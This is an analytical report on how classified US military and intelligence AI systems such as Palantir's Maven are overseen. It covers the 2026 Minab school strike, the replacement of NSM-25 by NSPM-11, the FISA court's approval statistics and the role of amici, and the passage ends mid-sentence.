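# Designing oversight bodies for AI systems that cannot be publicly audited

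## What is a classified AI system, and who checks it now?

A classified AI system is one whose design, data, use or results a government keeps secret by law for national security reasons. In the United States, the armed forces and intelligence agencies run most of them. They use AI to sort surveillance material, flag people as possible threats and help choose targets in war. Reporters, academics and the people affected cannot lawfully examine such a system, so someone with a security clearance has to do it for them. An overseer is any body whose job is to check a program from outside the unit that runs it. Congress set up the first American overseers of secret programs in the 1970s, after scandals over domestic spying, without AI in mind.

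To audit an ordinary government AI system, outsiders need some description of the system, some of its data, a record of where officials use it, and its results. A secret program may withhold all of these, often for reasons that make sense individually. A description of a detection tool helps an adversary evade it. Training data can expose an informant or an intercept. A list of uses is nearly a list of operations, and an enemy can use error rates to find where the system fails. Together, these restrictions leave outsiders with nothing to test.

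Officials can keep secret whether they followed a rule, even when the rule itself is public. The Pentagon's public policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires a review of certain weapons before the military fields them. In October 2023, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through this review (DefenseScoop, 2023).

American policy documents mostly use a wider category, the "national security system". The law firm Covington (2024) summarized the definition as covering information systems that involve intelligence activities, military command or weapons, as well as any system classified in the interest of defense or foreign policy. The rules on national security AI therefore also cover some unclassified systems.

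### What these systems do

Much of the known use of AI is sorting, because agencies collect far more material than analysts can watch or read. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House national security lawyer, gives the example of Defense Department computer-vision tools that search thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity and, ultimately, potential targets. Analysts can check the footage such a tool flags, but the rest presumably gets much less human attention, which makes the tool's misses hard to count even from the inside. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, already uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Breaking Defense. The Brennan Center notes that the NSA also shares responsibility for a new classified process for testing frontier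 models.

Watchlisting and vetting are less well documented. The White House's October 2024 *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* lists uses of AI that call for extra safeguards. One is classifying a person as a known or suspected terrorist, an insider threat or some other national security threat, where the label could affect that person's liberty, job or immigration status. The entry is good evidence that officials expected agencies to use AI this way, but it does not identify any particular system. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) points to social media monitoring and facial recognition at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security as programs with direct consequences for Americans' constitutional rights. People wrongly flagged by a secret system will often never learn of it, so they may never make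 the kind of complaints that expose errors in, for example, a benefits system.

### Maven and the Minab school strike

Targeting support has the fullest public record, because of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. The Pentagon's main tool was the Maven Smart System, a platform from the company Palantir that merges intelligence from many sources and helps officers use it to plan strikes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that officers plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that Maven helped the military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it.

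It is less clear how much of the target selection Maven did. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and to help pick the weapons. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lists reported uses that go further, including evaluating whether a strike would be legal. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Software that proposes a target plays a larger part in the decision than software that speeds up work on a target people have already picked, and the public record does not settle which happened in most cases.

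On that first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Published counts put the dead at about 150 to 180, most of them children. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, as Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. A target file from before the wall would have shown the school and base as a single military compound. By 2026, the school had a website and was active on social media.

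Officials quickly accepted in private that the missile was American. By March 12, a preliminary assessment had put the United States at fault and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation, a US official told NPR in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026). Two more people confirmed the initial finding in a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which pointed to an intelligence error. Maven's role in the strike was harder to establish. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike looked like a common human error of wartime, in a story that also ran in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. When asked in late June, President Trump had not read the Pentagon's report and said "I don't think it was us", according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The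 Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

A later Los Angeles Times investigation, as summarized by The Decoder, reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because the military's systems did not communicate with one another. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) repeats a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency". In September Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unreleased internal review, reported that investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, repeats those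 findings, as does a French news item, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, which names Maven as the system. Both rely on the Bloomberg story, so they do not corroborate each other.

The officials who spoke in March and the investigators who reported in September could both be right. An old file, a correction stuck in another database, a warning that people clicked past and too few staff to catch the error would together be enough to cause this strike, even if the model's reasoning was sound. "Overreliance on AI" may then refer to the pace of work that the software made possible. A commentary in Lawfare similarly blames how the Defense Department uses such tools more than the presence of AI. But almost all of the information in these accounts comes from anonymous officials, some of whom have an interest in where the blame falls.

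Congress has had little success getting an official account. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in writing whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and 46 Senate Democrats sent a similar request. An officer from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign, took over the investigation. Egypt Independent reported that, according to lawmakers, this officer submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command has held it since. On May 19 the head of Central Command said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). On July 13 lawmakers again demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released its review when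 Bloomberg's story came out in September, according to Erfan.

The public still does not have the report, the date of the imagery in the target file, any record of whether Maven or a person nominated the site, or the name of whoever dismissed the alerts. An investigator with the right clearance could probably learn most of this from system logs and interviews.

### The double black box

Deeks calls the general problem a "double black box". The outer box is classification, which hides the program from the public and from much of the government. The inner box is the AI model, whose internal processes users and even programmers generally cannot follow. An official who acts on a recommendation may therefore be unable to explain why the system made it. A security clearance gives an overseer access to the program but does not make the model easier to understand.

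Deeks argues that the inner box worsens each difficulty overseers already have. A government lawyer deciding whether an operation is lawful must now also ask whether an AI tool's data and error rates make it lawful to rely on the tool, and may be unable to trace the training data if a contractor did the training. A legislator investigating a bad outcome has to divide the blame among a commander, an operator and an algorithm. In the book that develops the idea, according to Patel's review, Deeks adds that Congress may not know how much autonomy a weapon had, or whether analysts used AI to produce a key intelligence report, and so may not know which incidents deserve an inquiry.

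Deeks would have the executive branch notify Congress of certain AI decisions, much as it now reports covert actions and the use of force. Patel doubts this part of the remedy because those existing duties apply to separate, identifiable acts. A system that supports battlefield command may run around the clock and shape thousands of small judgments, and someone would have to define which of them count as reportable events.

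Judging by the Minab record, the two boxes do not always matter equally. Nearly everything the press has learned about the strike concerns the outer one: an old image, an unread note and an ignored warning. Finding these things required access to the files, but no one had to interpret a neural network. The inner box would matter more for questions such as why the system ranked one site above another, or whether it tends to mistake a certain kind of civilian building for a military one. An overseer of classified AI must be able to investigate both kinds of question, and the existing bodies have practice mainly with the first.

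### The existing overseers

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, rules in secret on government requests to conduct surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). The Chief Justice picks its eleven members from among sitting federal district judges, for terms of up to seven years. Normally only the government appears before the court (ex parte). The judges review what the government files, and can ask for more information, refuse a request or require changes. To get approval for surveillance of an individual target, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702 of the act, which lapsed in June 2026, the court instead approved surveillance of foreigners abroad as a program, for a year at a time. Patel notes that the program had nearly 300,000 targets in 2024, with no individual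 orders. Deeks expects the court to ask about the training data and error rates of AI tools behind a surveillance request. Patel thinks it is unclear whether the court would ask, and suggests that Congress require the government to disclose this information.

Since 2015 the court has also been able to call on amici, outside lawyers with security clearances who advise it. The presiding judges of the court and of its appeals court name a pool of at least five people. A judge appoints one when a case raises a novel or significant question of law, unless the judge finds the appointment unsuitable. An amicus may see the government's application and any other material the court considers relevant. An amicus can argue against the government, which nobody else in the proceedings does, but cannot order anything.

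Each inspector general works inside a single department or agency, which they audit and investigate, and reports to both its head and Congress. The president appoints those at the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the CIA and the NSA with the Senate's consent, while some smaller agencies choose their own. By law an inspector general may see all of the agency's records and may subpoena documents from outsiders. The secretary of defense can halt an inquiry on national security grounds, but must tell Congress why. Inspectors general make findings and recommendations, and the agency decides whether to act on them.

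The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is a five-seat federal board that reviews counterterrorism programs. The president nominates its members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board is entitled to classified records from any executive agency and publishes what it can of its reports. However, it can only advise, and it currently has fewer than the three members it needs for a quorum. It has some experience with AI from examining facial recognition at airport checkpoints. Patel considers this type of body critical, but thinks its mission and resources would have to grow a great deal before it could cover all national security AI.

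The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence oversee U.S. intelligence activities. Party leaders in each chamber choose the members. The law requires the president to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of these activities, but the president may tell only eight senior legislators about the most sensitive covert actions. The committees can hold closed hearings, issue subpoenas and write the bill that authorizes intelligence spending. They cannot order an agency to stop a program; Congress has to pass a law or withhold the money to do that. Deeks writes that the committees sometimes work hard at oversight but are held back by thin staffing, limited expertise and politics.

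These mandates cover AI unevenly, as the case of Maven illustrates. The FISA court and its amici deal with surveillance, so they never review a tool that selects military targets abroad. The PCLOB's remit is counterterrorism, which mostly excludes a war against a state. The intelligence committees can ask about the intelligence in a target file, but the armed services committees handle the conduct of a war. The only standing bodies that could examine how the military used Maven on February 28 are therefore the Pentagon's own inspector general and several committees with overlapping jurisdiction.

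### The 2024 framework and what remains of it

For about nineteen months, the executive branch also had written rules for this kind of AI. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), known as NSM-25, introduced them. The Framework to Advance AI Governance, the same document that listed threat classification among the sensitive uses, contained the details.

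Agencies were barred from nine uses of AI, including tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, inferring someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone, and removing the human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A second list covered "high-impact" uses, which were allowed under conditions. The general definition of high-impact use was one in which the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, rights or safety. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against this definition.

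Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to weigh the expected benefits against the risks in writing, judge whether the data suited the purpose and test the system under realistic conditions. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not to use the system. It also had to train operators, guard against their relying too heavily on the system and, "to the extent practicable", have someone outside the development team evaluate it. The agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year at a time, and could renew the waiver, after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations or gravely damage national security. A waiver had to reach the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days.

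Almost all of this information stayed within the executive branch. Each agency sent its yearly inventory of high-impact uses to the national security adviser, and, as Patel points out, no provision required a public version. The public was entitled only to the total number of waivers, any categories that departments added to the two lists, and as much of the annual oversight reports as classification allowed. The chief AI officer who granted waivers was also responsible for removing barriers to AI adoption. In Patel's judgment, the privacy offices that were supposed to do much of the checking have historically lacked the access and resources for it.

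One of the framework's rules, in force when the missile hit Minab, barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack, or to identify whether noncombatants were present, without rigorous testing and oversight by trained personnel. It is not public whether Maven was used for either purpose on the Minab target. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon considered Maven subject to the framework at all, since AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons fell under Directive 3000.09 instead. The framework also gave nobody outside the government a right to enforce it.

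On June 5, 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance" with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That guidance included the framework, which existed to carry out a section of NSM-25. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justified the change by saying that the Biden memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

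EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum has no equivalent to the framework's prohibitions and minimum practices. Nguyen and Horowitz are more favorable in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change because both presidents made human commanders answerable for AI, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, even reads the memorandum and a second June order on AI security as a turn toward caution. EPIC has the stronger point on oversight, because accountability through the chain of command makes the people who run a system responsible for it without giving anyone else the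 job of checking them.

Trump gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director 90 days, until September 3, to issue a replacement policy for AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. A classified annex was due the same day. No public sign of the new policy had appeared by early December 2026. The committee's members include the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence, each acting through a chief information officer, according to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). Officials of the agencies that use these systems are therefore helping to write the rules for them.

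In late 2026, then, the position is roughly this:

- The lists of prohibited and high-impact uses, the minimum practices, the inventories and the waiver rules have lapsed as government-wide requirements. Individual agencies may still follow internal rules that they wrote under the framework, since Trump told them to revise those only after the new policy comes out.
- NSPM-11 itself is in force. It forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance, and leaves compliance to commanders and agency heads.
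- Directive 3000.09 still stands in its January 2023 version. Trump ordered a rewrite, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* records, and the Pentagon has not visibly published one.
- Privacy and civil liberties officers keep their posts and their reporting duties, because those rest on a statute.

The June memorandum also weakened an informal check. Deeks had counted technology companies among the outsiders who might restrain secret uses of AI, but Patel did not share that hope. When Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred its model from lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Under the memorandum, agencies must now end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and must make sure that no vendor can disable a system the military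 depends on. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes that this leaves open whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use.

### Five tests for an overseer

An overseer can be strong in one respect and helpless in another, so it is useful to ask five separate questions about each body.

- Access: can it see the system, the data, the logs and the people who run them, without depending on the agency's goodwill? For Minab that would mean the target file and the record of who dismissed the alerts.
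- Technical competence: can its staff understand what they see, and run tests of their own when the documents do not answer the question?
- Independence: can the president or the agency choose, starve or fire the people doing the checking? The officer who investigated the Minab strike came from outside Central Command, but still worked for the Pentagon.
- Binding power: can it approve, stop or change a program, or may it only advise and report?
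- Disclosure: can it get its findings to Congress and the public if the agency objects? Executive officials normally decide what part of a secret document anyone may publish, a process called declassification review. The Minab investigators were able to interview the service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and their report stayed with the command whose strike they had investigated.

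## Does the FISA court approve nearly everything it is asked to?

Of the existing overseers, the FISA court has the strongest binding power. Except in emergencies and some other narrow cases, the government cannot lawfully start surveillance under FISA until a judge signs an order. That power means little if judges approve whatever the government requests, and critics have long called the court a "rubber stamp" because its published approval rate was above 99%.

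Figures for the same year can support either the critics or the court. For 2025, the Justice Department counts 250 final applications for electronic surveillance, all of which the court approved. The federal courts' administrative office counts 257 proposed applications for surveillance or physical search, of which the judges granted 157 (61%) as proposed. Both counts are correct, but they start at different points in a procedure that mostly takes place before the official filing.

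### From proposed application to order

One of the court's eleven judges is on duty in Washington each week and handles most of what comes in. Under the court's Rule 9(a), except in emergencies, the government must submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. The proposed application is a near-final text with a draft order attached, lacking only the signatures of the senior officials who must approve it. The court says its staff do not tell the government who the duty judge will be until that deadline has passed, so that government lawyers cannot seek out a lenient one.

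A lawyer on the court's staff then checks the proposal against the statute, often calling the Justice Department with questions. The lawyer writes an analysis for the judge that points out weaknesses and may recommend a hearing, an amicus or a demand for more facts. After reading the proposal and the analysis, the judge tells the government whether to expect approval, a request for more information, a hearing, added conditions, or refusal of some or all of the request.

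At this point the government can add facts, narrow the request, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged or drop it. If it goes ahead, it files a signed final version. The judge can still alter the order, for example by shortening the surveillance or requiring special reports, and must give written reasons for a refusal. But by then the government and the judge usually know the outcome, and the government has usually rewritten or withdrawn anything the judge was going to reject.

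Most of this negotiation is informal. Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, described it in two letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Walton (2013) wrote that court staff talked to government lawyers every day over secure telephones and met them in person anywhere from once a month to three times a week.

### Two approval rates for one year

In an April letter to Congress, the Department of Justice (2026) reported both sets of numbers for 2025. By the department's own method, which counts final applications, the government filed 254 applications for surveillance, physical search or both, and 250 of them included electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and modified the orders in eight.

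The administrative office starts from the proposed versions. It counted 257, with these results:

- 157 granted as proposed (61%)
- 82 modified (32%)
- 15 denied in part (6%)
- 3 denied in full (1%)

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts defines these terms in its report for 2024. An order counts as modified if the court made a substantive change to the government's draft, such as a shorter duration, a new reporting requirement, a different description of the target, or different minimization procedures (the rules on what agencies may keep and share about Americans). A partial denial means the judge approved some targets, accounts, places or methods and refused others. Full denials include applications that the government abandoned after learning that the judge would not grant them.

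The Justice Department counts eight modifications and the administrative office counts 82, mostly because they count at different stages. If the government rewrites its draft order to suit the judge and then files it, the office records a modification and the department records an approval without modification. Their totals also differ by three, which is the number of full denials. This suggests that the government never filed those three applications in final form.

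Even the administrative office's count omits some of the court's interventions. When a judge doubts the evidence and the government supplies more, the application still counts as granted if the order stays the same. The court says this happens regularly, so the share of applications that passed without any intervention was probably below 61%.

In 2025, the FISA court granted at least part of what the government wanted in 254 of 257 proposals. But in about four cases out of ten, the judge required a different order from the one proposed or refused part or all of the request.

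### The record since 1979

*Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, compiled by the privacy group EPIC, lists more than 15,000 applications up to the end of 2002 and no rejections. The nearest thing to a rejection came in 1997, when a judge declined to approve an application as written and let the government amend it. In 2002, the court approved two applications with changes. The government appealed to the three-judge Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which told the lower court to grant the applications as submitted.

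IVN's *FISA Court Rejected Zero Surveillance Requests from NSA, FBI in 2015* quotes a tally by the technology site ZDNet of 38,365 approvals and 12 rejections from 1979 to 2015, a rejection rate of about 0.03%. The first four recorded rejections came in 2003. Critics who call the court a "rubber stamp" rely largely on numbers like these.

In July 2013, soon after Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance, Reggie Walton, the court's presiding judge, told senators that the widely quoted 99% approval rate covered only final applications. It did not show how many applications the government had changed or withheld after hearing from the court. The court had just begun to keep its own tally. From July through September 2013, 24.4% of the matters submitted involved substantive changes to the information the government provided or the authority it received, as a result of the court's questions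 or actions. For all of 2013, the Justice Department, using its own method, counted 34 modifications among 1,588 surveillance applications, or about 2%.

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 requires the administrative office to publish its own count every year, and EPIC's series switches to that count from 2016. Modifications in the series jump from 80 in 2015 to 310 in 2016, and rejections from 5 to 34. Because the counting method changed between those years, the increases do not by themselves show that the judges became stricter.

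| Year | Proposed applications | Granted as proposed | Modified | Denied in part or in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,485 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| 2017 | 1,372 | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| 2018 | 1,142 | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| 2019 | 863 | 68% | 26% | 6% |
| 2020 | 489 | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| 2021 | 391 | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| 2022 | 358 | 70% | 24% | 6% |
| 2023–24 | 637 | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| 2025 | 257 | 61% | 32% | 7% |

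The percentages come from EPIC's counts through 2022, the court's combined figures for 2023 and 2024, and the Justice Department's letter for 2025.

Denials peaked at 71 in 2017. Counting every type of application, The Washington Times (2018) reported 26 full and 50 partial denials that year and called it a record, compared with 21 rejections in the court's earlier history. That comparison greatly exaggerates the difference, because most of the earlier history used the old method. Denials made up a slightly larger share of applications in 2025 than in 2017, because the number of applications had fallen by more than 80%.

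The drop to 61% in 2025 is the largest one-step change in the table, and the published figures do not explain it. The judges may have become stricter, or the applications weaker. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 may also have contributed, because it required the government to put more information in its applications, including evidence that might clear the target.

### The comparison with criminal wiretaps

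Judges who rule on wiretaps in ordinary criminal investigations also hear only from the government, and they also rarely refuse. Walton noted that five of 13,593 requests for criminal wiretaps went unauthorized from 2008 through 2012. EPIC's series shows three rejections among about 8,400 FISA applications in the same years, which is about the same rate. Walton's claim that the criminal approval rate was higher holds if applications the government withdrew count against the FISA total. More recently, the FISA court has said that its judges deny or modify applications more often than district judges do with criminal wiretaps, even by the Justice Department's method.

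The comparison shows that a very high approval rate is normal when judges hear only one side and the government chooses which applications to bring. This is good evidence that the FISA court is not unusually lax, but it does not establish that either group of judges examines applications closely enough.

Criminal wiretaps are also subject to a later check that most FISA surveillance is not. The target of a criminal wiretap generally receives notice after it ends, and a defendant can challenge the evidence in open court. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, counts the equivalent FISA notices in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The government gave notice in six criminal proceedings in 2025 that it intended to use certain FISA information, up from two the year before. The court's individual orders covered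 an estimated 606 targets in 2025. For almost all of them, the judge who signed the order is the only person outside the executive branch who will ever test the government's case, so the same approval rate is less reassuring for FISA orders than for criminal wiretaps.

### Testing the "rubber stamp" charge

*FISA Court* (2013), from Senator Dianne Feinstein's office, presented Walton's figure of one in four as clear proof that the court does not rubber-stamp requests. But Walton had warned that it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

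The defenders are right that a 99% approval rate doesn't show the court is lenient, but early filtering doesn't show that it is strict either. Government lawyers who learn the judge's view in advance have little reason to file an application that will fail, so nearly all final applications would succeed whether the judges were strict or lenient. Filtering removes requests that fall below the court's standard, however low that standard is. If the judges accepted thin evidence, the Justice Department would learn to bring thin cases, and the approval rate would be about the same.

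Changes in the rate are ambiguous for the same reason. *The FISA Court Accepted 9% Fewer Combined Applications Last Year* (2018), from emptywheel, a blog critical of government surveillance, reports that outright rejections of combined surveillance and search applications rose from 8 in 2016 to 18 in 2017. A defender of the court could call that vigilance, but the blog called it alarming because it suggested that the government was trying to spy on people whom the judges did not accept as foreign agents. The blog also noted that the government sometimes moves surveillance elsewhere after the court rejects a practice. The hardest cases then disappear from the statistics.

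The modification figures count an extra progress report the same as a rewritten set of rules on Americans' data. The rise from 21% to 32% in 2025 could therefore reflect much tighter control of surveillance or the court starting to ask for reports routinely.

A bigger gap is that an approval rate, however one counts it, doesn't show whether the applications were accurate. A judge works from the facts that the government supplies, so if an agent leaves out something that undercuts the case, even a careful judge may sign the order. The Justice Department's inspector general found such errors in applications that the court had approved. According to an index kept by the Federation of American Scientists, the court ordered the government in December 2019 to explain how it would make FBI applications accurate.

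The rates also leave out most of the surveillance. Individual orders covered 606 targets, while Section 702 surveillance covered an estimated 349,823 in the same year. Agency staff picked the Section 702 targets under rules that the judges had approved. The Justice Department's count of surveillance applications excludes Section 702. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts includes it in its own count, but the executive branch at first classified the number of Section 702 requests for 2024. The office removed those redactions in June 2025, according to its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* page.

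According to the court, every Section 702 application since 2015 has ended with substantive modifications. The court has also found the government's submissions legally deficient three times. This record is weaker evidence of automatic approval than the figures for individual orders, although here too "substantive" covers changes that vary widely in importance. It is also more relevant to AI, because an overseer of a targeting or watchlisting system would be approving rules and tests for a tool that makes thousands of judgments, much as the court approved procedures under Section 702.

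The rare cases in which someone argued against the government provide another kind of evidence. Yahoo refused to comply with surveillance directives in 2007 and lost in the FISA court and on appeal. In 2022 a company or person whose name is still secret challenged a Section 702 directive. The court modified the directive, and the appeals court upheld that decision in 2023. Two cases are too few to calculate a rate, but in the second the judges sided with an outsider in a dispute over a secret program.

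The court and the Justice Department could publish better measures, mostly without exposing any target:

- Modifications by type, so that readers can tell a dropped target from an added report.
- The number of applications that judges approved only after demanding more facts. Walton's tally in 2013 included these.
- Separate results for new applications and renewals.
- The error rate in a random sample of approved applications, after auditors compare each one with the FBI's case file.
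- Second rulings on a sample of old applications, by judges who do not know the original outcome.

The audit would check whether the stated facts were true. Second rulings by different judges would show how much the result depends on the judge, but they could miss leniency shared by the whole court.

### Two refusals in 2025

On January 28, 2025, the court refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique. Besides probable cause about the target, FISA requires probable cause that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, each "facility" under surveillance, such as a particular phone. The judge found that the FBI had not shown this for each facility. The court had appointed an amicus because the case raised new legal questions.

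In July, ODNI (2025) published the opinion with News Release 14-25, leaving the legal analysis readable but blacking out details of the targets, the technique and the technology. Readers can see which rule the judge applied, but cannot check whether the judge understood the technology or applied the rule well.

This refusal does not show up in the Justice Department's figures, in which the court approved all of the year's applications for electronic surveillance. The government may never have filed this application in final form, or it may be the one application the court carried over from 2024, since the department's totals cover only applications filed in 2025. Either way, someone reading only the department's count would not know that the court had turned down a new surveillance technique.

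The decision is the clearest recent public example of the court rejecting a secret tool. But the court's stated reason was that the statute ties surveillance to specific facilities and the proposed use did not fit. A judge can decide that without measuring how often a technique makes mistakes. An AI system that fits the statute but performs badly would be a harder test, and this opinion gives little evidence of how the court would handle it.

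The other refusal concerned surveillance of the drug trade. In the 2024 law, Congress had widened FISA's definition of foreign intelligence to include information about the international trade in opioids, cocaine and similar drugs. The government then asked the court to approve a new category of Section 702 surveillance for this purpose, and the court denied the request on February 20, 2025. It found that the plan generally met the requirements of FISA and the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, but it wanted the NSA's and CIA's rules for searching and keeping the data to include FISA's stricter standard for information about Americans. Under FISA, such information must be *necessary* to a foreign intelligence purpose, while information about a foreigner need only relate to one.

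The agencies amended the rules, and the court approved the request on April 9, seven weeks after refusing it. The new wording governs how analysts handle Americans' messages, and the agencies added it because a judge would not sign without it, though a critic could fairly say that the government still got its program. Simply counting denials would give equal weight to the January decision, which blocked the FBI's proposed use of a technique, and the February one, which delayed a program and improved the program's rules.

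Both outcomes became public months later. The opinions on the drug program came out on August 19, 2025, according to ODNI (2026). For most of that spring and summer, outsiders could judge the court only by older statistics.

### After the lapse of Section 702

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. After a House vote to extend the law failed, *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Section 702 had never lapsed before. *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (ABC News, 2026) reported that members of both parties had helped defeat a temporary extension.

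The surveillance continued after that day because the law lets existing court orders run until they expire. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the court approved another year of surveillance in March 2026, in an opinion that the government had not published by late June. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that while those orders last, which should be until about March 2027, the old rules still apply to them and the judges keep their oversight. The judges can still act on the compliance reports agencies must send them, and can limit or end the surveillance if they are dissatisfied. They can also hear challenges from communications companies and hold a company in contempt if it defies an order to cooperate.

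Some lawmakers worried that companies would stop cooperating and go to court. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to ultimately fail. That view has a precedent from 2008, when the FISA court ruled that it could still enforce directives issued under the Protect America Act, the predecessor of Section 702, after that law had expired.

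Once the orders run out, the government will generally need an individual order for each target of the surveillance that Section 702 covered, unless Congress restores the program. The court could not handle that many applications at its present size. It handled 257 applications for surveillance or search in 2025, while Section 702 had almost 350,000 targets. Many of those targets would also not qualify for an individual order, which requires probable cause. Section 702 set a much lower standard, requiring only that a target be a foreigner abroad who was likely to have or communicate foreign intelligence.

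The FISA court may therefore stop supervising some of the surveillance. In June, the Republican chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. The Congressional Research Service also lists a narrow existing power that lets the president approve certain surveillance of foreign governments for up to a year without a court order. The court can refuse only what the law requires the government to bring to it, so its approval rate would not include surveillance conducted under the president's authority alone.

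## Did adding outside lawyers change the FISA court's decisions?

The FISA court still decides most matters after hearing only from the government. Since 2015, its judges have been able to appoint an amicus, an outside lawyer with a security clearance, to argue the other side. Judges on the FISA court and its appeals court made 32 such appointments from 2017 through 2024. In the cases on public record, the judges mostly sided with the government. Amici have probably won some changes to the rules on how agencies handle Americans' information, but this is hard to prove.

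### Why one-sided hearings became a problem

When Congress debated FISA in 1978, several members objected to ex parte hearings, in which the judge hears only from the government. Representative George Danielson asked who would be the "counter-advocate" when the government applied for a warrant. Senator William Hathaway suggested designating someone to protect the person whose phone the government wanted to tap. Most members accepted the arrangement because judges issue ordinary search warrants the same way.

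The comparison with search warrants became much weaker after 2001, when the court began to approve whole programs. As Patel and Koreh recount in *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021), the court let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk, on the theory that some might identify people linked to a terrorism investigation. Under Section 702, the judges reviewed general rules for choosing targets. Such rulings affect millions of people and often depend on a disputed reading of a statute, the kind of question on which judges normally most need opposing briefs. James Robertson, a former FISA court judge, said in 2013 that the law behind Section 702 had "turned the FISA Court into something like an administrative agency".

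Government lawyers in an ex parte hearing have a heightened duty of candor. They must tell the judge every material fact, including the ones that hurt their case. The duty is less effective at bringing out opposing legal arguments, since few lawyers will write the best possible brief against their own client.

### The special advocate that Congress rejected

After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, members of Congress proposed giving the government a permanent opponent in the FISA court. The most ambitious bills would have created an independent office led by a "special advocate". Depending on the bill, the advocate could have joined cases, demanded some evidence from the government, asked the court to reconsider old orders and appealed unfavorable rulings. The leading bills would have made the advocate a full party to the case, according to *Procedural Protections in a Secret Court*, a law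 review article.

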